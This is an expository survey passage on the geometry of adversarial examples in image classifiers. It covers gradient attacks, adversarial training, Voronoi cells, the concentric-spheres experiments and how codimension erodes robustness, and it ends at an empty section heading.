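# The geometry of adversarial examples and adversarial training with Voronoi constraints

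## Decision boundaries, small perturbations and Voronoi cells

An adversarial example is an input that a machine-learning classifier labels wrongly, even though it differs only slightly from one the classifier labels correctly. Most of the research concerns images. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses the standard illustration, in which a neural network labels a photograph "panda" but mislabels it once someone adds a faint, carefully chosen pattern, although a person cannot tell the two pictures apart. The name comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which also reported that examples built against one network tend to be hard for others, including networks with a different number of layers or different training images. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, note that classifiers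 mislabel adversarial examples much more often than images with random noise, even where the noise is by far the larger change, which suggests that the direction of a change matters more than its size.

One line of research tries to explain adversarial examples through geometry. On this view, real images fill only a thin part of the space of all possible images, and a classifier can be right everywhere on that part even though its decision boundary runs close to it. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell formalized this idea with definitions and theorems in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018), then based a training method on it in *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (May 2019).

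### Images as points

A computer represents an image as a list of brightness values, one for each colour channel of each pixel, usually integers from 0 to 255. Images in CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, have 32 by 32 pixels and three channels, so each is a list of 3,072 numbers. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a 3,072-dimensional space, and changing the image moves the point.

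A classifier gives every point in this space a label, which divides the space into regions. The decision boundary is the set of points where the label changes. An image has an adversarial example nearby exactly when a region with a wrong label lies close to it.

Researchers commonly use two measures of distance, called norms, to define how close two images are. The max norm (ℓ∞) is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the images within a given max-norm distance of a picture form a box around it. The Euclidean norm (ℓ2) is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the images within a given Euclidean distance form a ball. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the adversary may make in the chosen norm. Researchers usually rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, so the budgets are fractions. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists standard budgets of 8/255 in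 the max norm or 0.5 in the Euclidean norm for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in the max norm for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

The two CIFAR-10 budgets allow quite different changes. Moving all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than three times the Euclidean budget. Under the Euclidean budget, an adversary can change a single value by half its range, but the box limits each value's change to 8/255.

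A shift of 8/255 in each input value is hard to notice, but it can change a classifier's label because the effects of many small shifts add up. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explain this in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* using a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If the adversary moves every value by ε in whichever direction raises the total, the total rises by ε·m·n, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average absolute weight. With 3,072 inputs, an average absolute weight of 0.1 and ε = 8/255, the total rises by about 9.6. Changing one value of average weight over its entire range would move the total by only 0.1. The combined effect grows with n, while the largest effect of changing a single value stays the same.

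A perturbation budget can also be too large for robustness to be possible. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an adversary allowed to change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey, which no classifier can label correctly.

A classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images it labels correctly. Its robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after the worst change an attack finds within the budget. An attack can miss adversarial examples, so robust accuracy measured this way is an upper limit on the true figure, and a weak attack makes a classifier look more robust than it is. The usual test today is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Among the CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel compared at the 8/255 budget, the most robust has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and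 a robust accuracy of 75.28%. The best ordinary model has a clean accuracy of 99.5%.

### Attacks, and training against them

A neural network learns by adjusting its weights to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The standard attacks use the same kind of optimization on the image, keeping the weights fixed and changing the pixels to increase the loss.

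The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does this in one step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and L the loss. The gradient ∇ shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss, and the attack moves every value by the full ε in that direction. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that the attack was designed for speed, not to find the smallest harmful change.

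The basic iterative method (BIM) of Kurakin and colleagues takes many small steps instead, recomputing the gradient each time. After each step, it clips any value that differs from the original by more than ε. Projected gradient descent (PGD) works almost the same way. The version that Mądry and colleagues made standard starts from a random point in the allowed set and, after each step, moves any point that has left the set to the nearest point inside it. If the set is a box, this is the same as clipping.

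Adversarial training uses such attacks to produce the training data. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as one optimisation problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed change δ to each training image x that makes the loss largest. The outer minimum is ordinary training, which looks for the weights that make this worst-case loss small on average over the data (𝔼 denotes the average). In practice, training alternates between attacking a batch of images with the current weights and updating the weights on the attacked images. The ball constraint requires x + δ to stay within distance ε of x. The name also applies to the max norm, where the ball is a box.

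If the inner maximum were solved exactly and the loss were small, no allowed perturbation could make the network misclassify a training image. Nobody can solve it exactly for a large network, but Mądry and colleagues offered evidence that PGD comes close. They restarted it 100,000 times from random points around each of several test images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. As they acknowledged, this does not exclude an isolated worse point that gradients never lead to. A network's measured robustness depends on the strength of the attacks used to train and test it. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% against FGSM and 45.8% against PGD with 20 steps. Networks that they trained against FGSM alone, at large budgets, had no robustness to PGD.

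They also drew a useful picture in which a straight line separates points of two classes and each point has a box around it. The line cuts through some of the boxes, and any part of a box on the wrong side of the line consists of adversarial examples. A boundary that goes around all the boxes has to bend much more, so a network needs more capacity to represent it.

### Voronoi cells and a case where balls collide

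That picture assumes that the boxes of different classes do not overlap. *Measuring Adversarial Robustness Using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary* (Kim, Parviainen and Malde, 2020) gives a small example in which they do. A point of class A lies at (1, 1) and a point of class B at (2, 1), each at the center of a Euclidean ball of radius 1. The points are 1 apart, so each ball contains the other point. No classifier can be robust at both points with this budget, because it would have to label the whole first ball A, including (2, 1), and the whole second ball B, including (1, 1).

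The usual measure, robust accuracy, can then perversely favor a classifier that ignores its input. The sensible classifier answers A to the left of x = 1.5 and B to the right. Its clean accuracy on these two points is 100%, but its robust accuracy at radius 1 is zero, because the adversary can push either point across the line. A classifier that always answers A has a clean accuracy and a robust accuracy of 50%, and no classifier can achieve a higher robust accuracy at this radius. At any radius below 0.5, the two measures no longer conflict, and the sensible classifier achieves 100% on both.

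The line x = 1.5 is a wall between two Voronoi cells. The Voronoi cell of a training point x is the set of all points at least as close to x as to any other training point:

$$\mathrm{Vor}(x) = \{\,x' : \|x'-x\| \le \|x'-z\| \ \text{ for every other training point } z\,\}$$

With Euclidean distance, the points equally far from x and another training point z form a flat wall halfway between them, at right angles to the line that joins them. In the example, (x − 1)² + (y − 1)² equals (x − 2)² + (y − 1)² exactly when x = 1.5. The cell of x is the region on its side of every such wall, and it is always convex. Together the cells fill the whole space and overlap only along their walls, however close the training points are. In the max norm, the walls can bend and the cells need not be convex.

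The nearest-neighbour classifier gives an input the label of the closest training point, so its output is constant within each cell. Its decision boundary therefore consists of the walls between cells of different classes. Adding a second class A point at (1, 3) creates a new wall along y = 2, between the two A points, but this wall is not part of the decision boundary because the label is A on both sides. The boundary between A and B now runs up the line x = 1.5 to (1.5, 2), then turns to follow the wall between (1, 3) and (2, 1), which lies on the line y = (x + 2.5)/2.

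Suppose a test image of class A sits at (1, 2.2). An attack that moves it straight towards the B point crosses the boundary after a distance of 0.78, but one that moves it to the corner needs only 0.54. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, used figures of this kind to correct an earlier claim that the smallest adversarial change always lies on a line towards some training point of another class. They also note that the time needed to compute a full Voronoi diagram grows exponentially with the dimension, which rules it out for images. Checking whether a given point lies in a given cell takes far less computation, because it requires only a list of distances. A network can therefore be trained with the cell instead of the ball as the adversary's limit, a method Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proposed in 2019.

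### Thin data in a large space

The geometric account assumes that the images of each class lie on a manifold (a curve, a surface or a higher-dimensional equivalent) with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. The data manifold is the union of these class manifolds. Its codimension is the dimension of the space minus the dimension of the manifold, which is the number of independent directions that lead off the manifold.

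Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's simplest example has two flat, parallel sheets a distance 2 apart, one per class. In three-dimensional space they are like a floor and a ceiling, with codimension 1. A classifier with its boundary at a height of 0.1 above the floor labels every point of both sheets correctly, but a push of just over 0.1 takes a floor point across the boundary. To withstand perturbations of size up to ε, a classifier must be correct throughout the tube, the set of all points within ε of the data manifold. Around the floor, the tube is a slab reaching ε above and below it. Because the tube has the full dimension of the space and the sheet has no thickness, classifying the whole tube correctly is a much stricter requirement than classifying the data correctly.

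Extra dimensions make it easier for a classifier to be vulnerable to small perturbations. If the same two sheets lie in a space of 102 dimensions, still separated only along the last one, the codimension is 100, and there are 99 directions in which neither sheet extends and the sheets do not differ. A classifier could add up the coordinates in those 99 directions and the last coordinate, and answer "ceiling" when the sum exceeds 1. The 99 coordinates are all zero on the data, so the classifier has perfect clean accuracy and no training point is evidence against its tilted boundary. But that boundary passes within 0.1 of both sheets, when it could have stayed 1 away.

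The best boundary in this example is the flat sheet midway between the two, and the decision axis generalizes it. A ball inflated around almost any point in space touches one class of data first. The decision axis consists of the points from which the ball touches two classes at the same moment. The reach is the smallest distance from the data manifold to this axis, and for the two sheets it is 1. In general the reach is half the smallest gap between classes, since the midpoint of the closest pair of points from different classes lies on the axis and no axis point can be nearer to the data than that. The decision axis separates the tubes of the different classes without error at any budget below the reach, but at larger budgets the tubes overlap. The size of the gaps in real image datasets has to be measured.

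Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that the axis depends on the norm for two concentric spheres. The Euclidean axis is the sphere halfway between them, but the Euclidean distance from the max-norm axis to the inner sphere shrinks in proportion to 1/√d as the dimension d grows. A boundary that gives the best possible protection against small changes to every pixel can therefore protect poorly against changes of small Euclidean length.

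Most of these tools come from computational geometry, especially from work on reconstructing a curve or surface from scattered points on it. That field uses the medial axis, which Harry Blum proposed in 1967 for analysing shapes in images. It contains every point with two or more nearest points on the data, whatever their class. A single horseshoe-shaped curve has a medial axis between its arms but no decision axis, because both arms have the same label. *Estimating the Reach of a Manifold* (2017) gives the older, classical definition of "reach", due to Federer, as the smallest distance from a set to its medial axis. Khoury had worked on surface reconstruction before he and Hadfield-Menell adapted these ideas to classifiers. They also borrowed the field's finding that when sample points lie densely on a surface, their Voronoi cells are narrow along the surface and long in the directions perpendicular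 to it, which are the directions that the tube adds.

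## Two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions

The tilted boundary between the floor and the ceiling labels every data point correctly, and all its errors lie off the data manifold. Several early defences assumed that adversarial examples always lie off the manifold. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues tested this assumption in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), better known as *Adversarial Spheres*, using data whose manifold they knew exactly. They found adversarial examples on the manifold, and proved that on these data even a model with a small error rate makes errors close to most points.

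### Errors that random testing misses

The data are points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, one of radius 1 and one of radius 1.3. Each sphere is a class. A classifier that compares a point's distance from the centre with 1.15 makes no mistakes. Its boundary is the decision axis, 0.15 from each sphere.

Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points and tested it on 10 million new points from each sphere. It classified all 20 million correctly. They then searched for errors using projected gradient descent with an unusual projection that rescaled the point to its original distance from the centre after each step. The point could move anywhere on its own sphere, but its correct label could not change. Any error the search found was a point that random sampling could have produced.

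The search found errors at a mean distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. In lower-dimensional tests, the search ended up finding no errors in 10 to 90 dimensions, and the mean distance settled at about 0.7 in 100 dimensions.

A simpler network shows how a classifier can be this accurate and still have errors. Gilmer and colleagues built one whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid. After a suitable rotation of the space, it assigns a point z to the inner sphere when

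$$\alpha_1 z_1^2 + \alpha_2 z_2^2 + \dots + \alpha_{500} z_{500}^2 < 1$$

The classifier is perfect exactly when every coefficient α lies between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. On the inner sphere the squared coordinates add up to 1, so the sum is an average of the coefficients weighted by those squares. For a random point no single weight is large, and the sum is close to the plain average of all 500 coefficients. Many coefficients can be wrong without causing errors on random points, as long as they balance out. An adversary can move the point towards the axes whose coefficients exceed 1 until the sum also exceeds 1 and the point is misclassified.

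With 50 million training points, this network learned 500 correct coefficients. With one million, it still made no errors on 20 million test points, but most of its coefficients were wrong (325 according to the paper's text, 394 according to a caption). Gilmer and colleagues put its error rate at about 10⁻²⁰ in the text and 10⁻¹¹ in the caption. When they started training from a perfect set of coefficients, the average loss fell, the worst-case loss rose, and after 1,000 steps the network had adversarial examples.

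### Why a spherical cap is the worst case

Let E be the set of points on the inner sphere that a classifier gets wrong, μ(E) the share of the sphere it covers, and d(E) the average distance from a random point on the sphere to the nearest point of E. Gilmer and colleagues proved that, for any classifier that is right on at least half of the inner sphere,

$$d(E) \le O\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu(E))}{\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

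Here n is the number of dimensions, and Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. The O allows for a constant factor, which was close to 1 when they checked the formula against simulated points.

The proof finds how to place errors of a fixed total area so that the average distance from a point on the sphere to the nearest error is as large as possible. The best arrangement is a single round cap. Scattered errors are worse because each patch has its own neighbourhood. By the isoperimetric inequality for spheres, which *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) applies to the same data, a cap has the smallest neighbourhood of any set of the same area, whatever the neighbourhood's width. A cap therefore leaves the most points outside its neighbourhood at every width, which makes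 the average distance largest. So for a given error rate, a cap is the best case for the classifier.

The second step is to find where the cap begins. On an ordinary globe of radius 1, a cap with 1% of the area begins at a height of 0.98, close to the pole. In 500 dimensions, the squares of the 500 coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is about 1/√500, or 0.045. The height of a random point above the equator roughly follows a normal curve with that standard deviation, so the highest 1% of points are those above 2.33 × 0.045, or about 0.10. The cap therefore begins about 0.10 above the equator, and nearly all the other points lie near the equator too. The average distance to the cap is about 0.10, and no other set of errors covering 1% of the sphere has a larger average distance.

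Reducing the error rate increases that distance only slowly. To double it to 0.21, a classifier would have to reduce its error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000.

Gilmer and colleagues compared 60 trained networks with this limit, using three architectures and training sets of different sizes. Wherever the error rate was high enough to measure, the distance to the nearest error was close to that of a cap. The first network, whose mean distance was 0.18, probably fell short of the limit. A cap at that distance would cover about 3 in 100,000 points and produce a few hundred errors in 10 million tests, but the network made none. Its errors must cover a much smaller area and be spread out so that they are closer to most points than a cap of the same area would be.

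They concluded that any remaining test error makes any model vulnerable on these data, and that the only defence is to make fewer errors. They also argued that a detector cannot tell adversarial examples from other errors, because most errors are close to some correctly classified point.

The theorem requires the classifier to make some errors. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, mistakenly describe it as showing that adversarial examples exist "even for an optimal classifier". The classifier that labels points by whether their distance from the centre is above or below 1.15 makes no errors on either sphere, so it has no adversarial examples on them.

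### The objection that the spheres were under-sampled

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell described the spheres as "under-sampled". Even with fifty million training points, a new point on the inner sphere is typically about 1.2 away from the nearest one, by the same normal approximation, which is four times the gap between the spheres. *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy* (2021) describes an experiment on data of this kind in which Nagarajan and Kolter moved every training point straight inwards or outwards to the other sphere and gave it that sphere's label. The moved points are as natural a sample as the originals, but a network trained on the originals misclassified all of them. Its decision boundary had bent so far around each training point that the matching point on the other sphere fell in the same class.

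Gilmer and colleagues noted that enough data and a suitable model remove the adversarial examples, as with the ellipsoid network. How much data is enough depends on the learner. In *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018) link every pair of points closer than some threshold and compute a feature from the resulting graph. They argue that this gives a nearly perfect robust classifier for the spheres from a modest number of points. Two random inner points are about 1.41 apart, an inner and an outer point about 1.64, and two outer points about 1.84, so a threshold of 1.5 links most inner points to each other and leaves the outer ones mostly unlinked.

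Khoury and Hadfield-Menell further claim that adversarial examples arise even when a classifier is right everywhere on the manifold, as with the boundary just above the floor. On the spheres, a classifier that compares the distance from the centre with 1.01 makes no errors, so Gilmer and colleagues' theorem does not apply to it. Yet moving the threshold to 1.15 would make it far more robust without changing its test error. The conclusion that reducing errors is the only defence therefore holds only against an adversary who stays on the spheres. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also measured how the problem grows as the number of directions off the data increases.

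Both kinds of adversarial example seem to occur with images. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) approximates each class's manifold with a generative model, a network trained to produce new images of that class. Ordinary attacks produced examples off this approximate manifold, but a search confined to it also found adversarial examples. Robustness to the examples on the manifold was essentially the same as accuracy on new images, as one would expect from the spheres, while robustness to ordinary attacks was independent of that accuracy.

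### Natural images

The sphere has a property called *concentration of measure*, which means that almost every point lies close to any set that is not too small. Whether the argument applies to photographs depends on how they are spread out.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a version for the cube of all possible images, with pixel values from 0 to 1. They count any nearby point with a different predicted label as an adversarial example, so their result covers classifiers that make no errors. If a classifier gives class c at most half of the cube, a random image of that class is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within Euclidean distance ε with probability at least

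$$1 - U_c\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

The published formula mistakenly has 2π in the exponent, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues corrected. U_c is the highest density of the class relative to a uniform distribution over the whole cube. For a class spread evenly over a tenth of the cube, U_c is 10, and at ε = 1 the probability is at least 93%, however many pixels the images have. For CIFAR-10, opposite corners of the cube are 55 apart.

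If the images of a class fill only a tiny volume, however, U_c is enormous and the bound is negative, and therefore vacuous. If they lie on a lower-dimensional manifold, U_c is infinite. The bound is also vacuous at the usual max-norm budget of ε = 8/255, where it is negative even for a class spread over the entire cube.

Shafahi and colleagues doubted that high dimension by itself makes classifiers easy to fool. They enlarged the images of MNIST, a benchmark of small grey handwritten digits, by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. They proved that doubling the width and height exactly doubles the Euclidean change needed to fool every possible classifier, so the change per pixel stays the same. They also compared the doubled digits with CIFAR-10, which has almost the same number of dimensions. Classifiers for CIFAR-10 were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial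 training, which Shafahi and colleagues attributed to the greater variety of its images.

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that if a robust classifier exists, at least one class must have nearly all its probability in a set whose volume shrinks exponentially with the dimension. This condition is not sufficient, since two classes could share the same small set, but a robust classifier does exist if the small sets are also well separated. In one of their examples, both classes lie on a single sphere. Points of the first class are all within 0.1 of a pole, with their distance from it spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, and the second class covers the rest of the sphere. The density at the pole is infinite, so the impossibility bound is vacuous, and a flat cut at distance 0.1 is a robust classifier. With a perturbation budget of 0.01, only about a tenth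 of the first class and almost none of the second are close enough to the cut to be misclassified.

A direct test on real data is to find a set that contains as many images as a classifier gets wrong, with as few other images as possible within the perturbation budget. Gilmer and colleagues tried this on MNIST with the images at one end of the direction in which the digits vary most. This set held 1% of the images, and the average Euclidean distance to it was 6.59. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to the nearest error was only 1.3. The digits vary mostly along about 100 of their 784 directions, so a set of errors can lie at the end of a long axis, far from most images. A sphere has no long axis because its points vary equally in every direction.

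Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, turned this into a general method. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they covered the dense clusters of images with boxes and treated everything outside the boxes as the error set. This set contained 14.2% of the images, and 29.2% were either in it or within 8/255 of it. Mądry and colleagues' network had a similar clean error rate, but its corresponding figure was 53.0%. On MNIST the gap was small, 8.3% against 10.7%, which suggested that the trained network was already near the limit.

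Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, got different results with a better search, which used error sets with a single flat boundary. On simulated data for which the true answer was 84.13%, their method gave 84.18%. On CIFAR-10, an error set containing 5.2% of the images grew to only 6.3% when they added everything within 8/255 of it. On MNIST, with a distance of 0.3, the set grew from 1.25% to 1.75%. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's list is wrong on 6.4% of clean images and 24.7% under attack, and concentration of measure can explain very little of that gap. The half-space result shows only that such an error set exists, and Prescott and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier with those errors may not be learnable.

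Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how small a volume image classes fill by enclosing each class in a box aligned with the directions in which its images vary. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the geometric mean of the box's side lengths was about 0.45 at 32 by 32 pixels and 0.05 at 96 by 96. The figures are rough because they had to add many altered copies of each image to get a usable estimate, but the impossibility bound is still very far from ruling anything out.

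Even so, the networks became easier to fool as the images grew. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks, some with adversarial training or other defences, on three image collections at widths from 64 to 400 pixels. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the number of pixels rose by a factor of 39. The mean squared change per pixel that fooled the most robust network on 90% of images fell by a factor of about 6 for food photographs and more than 20 for AI-generated images. If concentration of measure set the distance, the total Euclidean change would stay constant and the mean squared change per pixel would fall 39-fold. It would not fall at all if the larger images were only enlarged copies, as with Shafahi and colleagues' digits. The measured values lie in between, and the team leaves open how much of the fall is due to the images and how much to the networks.

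## Circles and planes with many directions off the data

The two spheres of Gilmer and colleagues have 499 dimensions in a 500-dimensional space, so their codimension is 1. Experiments on them therefore cannot show how having many directions off the data affects a classifier. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell built data sets in which they could vary only the codimension.

In CIRCLES, the two classes are circles in one plane with the same centre and radii 1 and 3. In PLANES, they are two parallel squares with sides of length 20, one at height 0 and one at height 2. The reach is 1 in both. To raise the codimension, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell added coordinates that are zero for every data point. This does not change the distances between the points or their labels.

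They also made sure that a lack of data could not be the cause. CIRCLES has 1,000 random training points on each circle, with an average spacing of 0.02 or less. The PLANES training points are at the corners of a square grid, and the test points are at the centres of the squares, as far from the training data as a point on the plane can be.

The network had one hidden layer of 100 units, more than enough to represent an almost perfectly robust boundary. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained it 20 times, for 250 passes through the data each time, and averaged the results. They attacked it with the Euclidean versions of FGSM and BIM, using 30 steps of length 0.05 for BIM. On CIRCLES, robustness fell steadily as the codimension rose from 1 to 500, under both attacks and with both Adam and stochastic gradient descent as the training algorithm.

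A nearest-neighbour classifier labelled almost all of the same adversarial examples correctly. This is a lenient test, because Khoury and Hadfield-Menell built the examples to fool the network rather than the nearest-neighbour classifier, but Pythagoras' theorem supports the result. If an adversary pushes a CIRCLES point a distance h straight out of the plane, its squared distance to every training point grows by exactly h², so the closest training point stays the same however many directions the adversary can choose from.

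Adversarial training left networks vulnerable on PLANES. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained against a PGD adversary with a budget of 1, but BIM still found adversarial examples at smaller budgets, and the budget it needed shrank as the codimension grew. Each test point lies exactly 1 from its nearest training points, on the edge of the radius-1 balls that training covered, so any push off the plane takes it outside them. Increasing the training set from 450 points to 1,682 and then 6,498 improved robustness, especially at low codimension, but the network trained on 6,498 points was still less robust than a nearest-neighbour classifier with 450.

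The results also depended on the attack. In a two-dimensional version of PLANES, the adversarially trained network had almost no gradient near the data. PGD stopped short of the boundary because its steps were sensitive to the gradient's size, but FGSM and BIM reached it because they use only the gradient's direction.

### Which way the perturbations point

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also measured the angle between each FGSM perturbation on CIRCLES, at a budget of 1, and the normal space, which contains every direction at right angles to the circle at that point. They averaged over 20 training runs. For comparison, the last column below gives the share of random directions that would pass the same test, which follows from the geometry alone.

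| Codimension | FGSM perturbations within 10° of the normal space | Random directions within 10° |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

At codimensions 1 and 10, the attack is much more closely aligned with the normal space than a random direction would be. At 100 and 500 the angles are weak evidence, because almost every direction in such a space is nearly perpendicular to a given curve. The normal space also includes the direction within the plane that leads to the other circle. At codimension 1 this is the only normal direction, and a perturbation along it moves toward the other class. The angles therefore show that attacks rarely move along the circle. The fall in robustness is better evidence that attacks exploit the added directions, since adding them was the only change.

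### Weights that training never changes

A network can learn the circles perfectly and still respond to coordinates that were zero throughout training. The reason lies in how gradient descent updates the first layer. Each hidden unit i multiplies the input x by a weight vector wᵢ and passes the result on if it is positive, or zero otherwise (this is the ReLU function). By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss L with respect to wᵢ is

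$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = \sum_j c_{ij}\,x_j$$

where the sum runs over the training inputs xⱼ and each cᵢⱼ is a single number. It depends on the current loss at xⱼ and on the later layers, and it is zero if the unit is inactive on that input. Every update therefore adds a combination of training inputs to the weights. If the third coordinate is zero in all the inputs, it is zero in every such combination, and the third entry of wᵢ keeps its random starting value for ever.

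On the data this value has no effect, because the network multiplies it by zero. An adversary can make the coordinate nonzero. Take the floor and ceiling with n unused coordinates, and a linear classifier that has learned to answer "ceiling" when the height exceeds 1, but still has random weights of typical size s on the unused coordinates. Together these weights form a vector of length about s√n, and the distance from the floor to the boundary is

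$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+s^2 n}}$$

With s = 0.1, the distance to the boundary is 0.995 for one unused coordinate, 0.71 for 99 and 0.1 for 9,999. The distance shrinks because the leftover weights tilt the boundary more as the number of unused coordinates grows.

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved that something similar happens in a network with one hidden layer. They assume that the data lie in a flat subspace of a d-dimensional space, with ℓ unused directions. The first-layer weights start as random normal numbers of variance 1/d, and training changes only these. The output weights stay at ±1/√m, where m is the number of hidden units. If k units are active at a data point, then with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16) the gradient of the network's output in the unused directions has length at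 least

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}$$

The result holds for any number of training points and any labels. When half the units are active and nearly all directions are unused, the bound is about 0.5. A matching upper bound is twice as large.

A large gradient suggests that an adversarial example is near, but does not guarantee one, because units switch on and off as the input moves. Melamed and colleagues therefore proved a second theorem, which shows that moving any data point far enough along one fixed direction off the data, forwards or backwards, flips its label. The distance needed is proportional to the network's output at that point. For training points near the margin, which are the least confidently classified, the output grows only about as fast as log² d, because training practically stops once outputs reach that size. An image with pixel values of ordinary size has a length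 of about √d, so when d is large, the perturbation these points need is tiny relative to the image.

This theorem requires ℓ, the number of unused directions, to be at least 32(m − 1)·log(m²d). A network of 100 hidden units would need about 64,000, but CIRCLES at codimension 500 has 499. Melamed and colleagues regard the condition as a limitation of their proof technique.

The gradient theorem applies at 499 directions, but its prediction does not quite match the steady fall on CIRCLES. The bound depends on ℓ/d, which is 0.82 at codimension 10 and rises only to 0.996 at codimension 500, so most of the damage should occur by codimension 10. The damage would keep growing in proportion to √ℓ if the starting weights did not shrink as d grows. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained the output weights, a case the theorem does not cover, and this could also magnify what training leaves of the starting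 weights.

The best support for the mechanism comes from intervening on it. If leftover weights cause the vulnerability, smaller starting weights should help. Reducing the starting variance from 1/d to about 1/d² caps the off-data gradient at 1/√d, so an adversary would need a perturbation about as long as the image itself. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights, also helps by shrinking every weight by a constant factor at each step. At 0.01% per step, an unused weight falls below 1% of its starting value in 50,000 steps.

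Melamed and colleagues tried the first remedy on three-layer networks, using points from a sphere in 28 of 784 dimensions and MNIST digits projected onto 32 dimensions. They divided the first layer's starting weights by increasingly large factors and attacked 200 points each time. As the factor grew, unrestricted attacks and attacks confined to directions off the data subspace both needed larger perturbations. The perturbation needed within the data subspace hardly changed, as one would expect if the leftover weights matter only off the data.

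Real images vary at least a little in every direction, although in CIFAR-10, 98 of the 3,072 directions hold 90% of the variance and 216 hold 95%. Training therefore does change the weights in the low-variance directions, but slowly, because the gradient in a direction is proportional to the size of the inputs there.

### An ideal boundary for each norm

All of this concerns Euclidean perturbations. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's theorem describes how the decision axis of two concentric spheres, with radii r₁ < r₂ in d dimensions, depends on the norm. The factor of 1/√d in the theorem comes from a short calculation.

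Place a small box on the north pole of the inner sphere, so that the centre of its bottom face touches the pole, and let it grow until its upper corners touch the outer sphere. Its centre is then equally far from both spheres in the max norm, so it lies on the max-norm axis. If the box has half-width Δ, its centre is also at Euclidean distance Δ from the pole. An upper corner has d − 1 coordinates of size Δ and one of r₁ + 2Δ, and it lies on the outer sphere, so

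$$(d-1)\Delta^2 + (r_1+2\Delta)^2 = r_2^2$$

When d is large, the first term makes up most of the difference between r₂² and r₁², so Δ is roughly √((r₂² − r₁²)/d) and shrinks as 1/√d. For Gilmer and colleagues' spheres, the exact value of Δ is 0.033, compared with 0.15 for the Euclidean axis. The smallest Euclidean perturbation that fools a network would therefore be less than a quarter as long if the network learned the max-norm axis exactly as it would be if the network learned the halfway sphere.

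In this example, the sphere halfway between the two classes is an optimally robust boundary in both the Euclidean and max norms, so Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's theorem does not establish their conclusion that no single boundary can be optimally robust in all norms. In the max norm, the classes come within 0.3/√500, or 0.0134, of each other along the diagonals, so no boundary can withstand a budget above 0.0067. Every point on the halfway sphere is at least 0.15 from the data in Euclidean distance, and a change of that length must move some coordinate by at least 0.15/√500, which is also 0.0067. The halfway sphere therefore reaches the limit. Training for the max norm can reduce Euclidean robustness here, but a boundary with the best Euclidean robustness also has the best worst-case robustness in the max norm.

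Khoury and Hadfield-Menell need only the one-way result for their argument. Schott and colleagues had found that Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, trained against max-norm attacks, had an accuracy of only 35% under Euclidean attacks, and called this overfitting to the max norm. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell reply that the network did what it was trained to do, and that a boundary suited to one norm should be expected to do worse under another.

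### Tilted boundaries and dimpled ones

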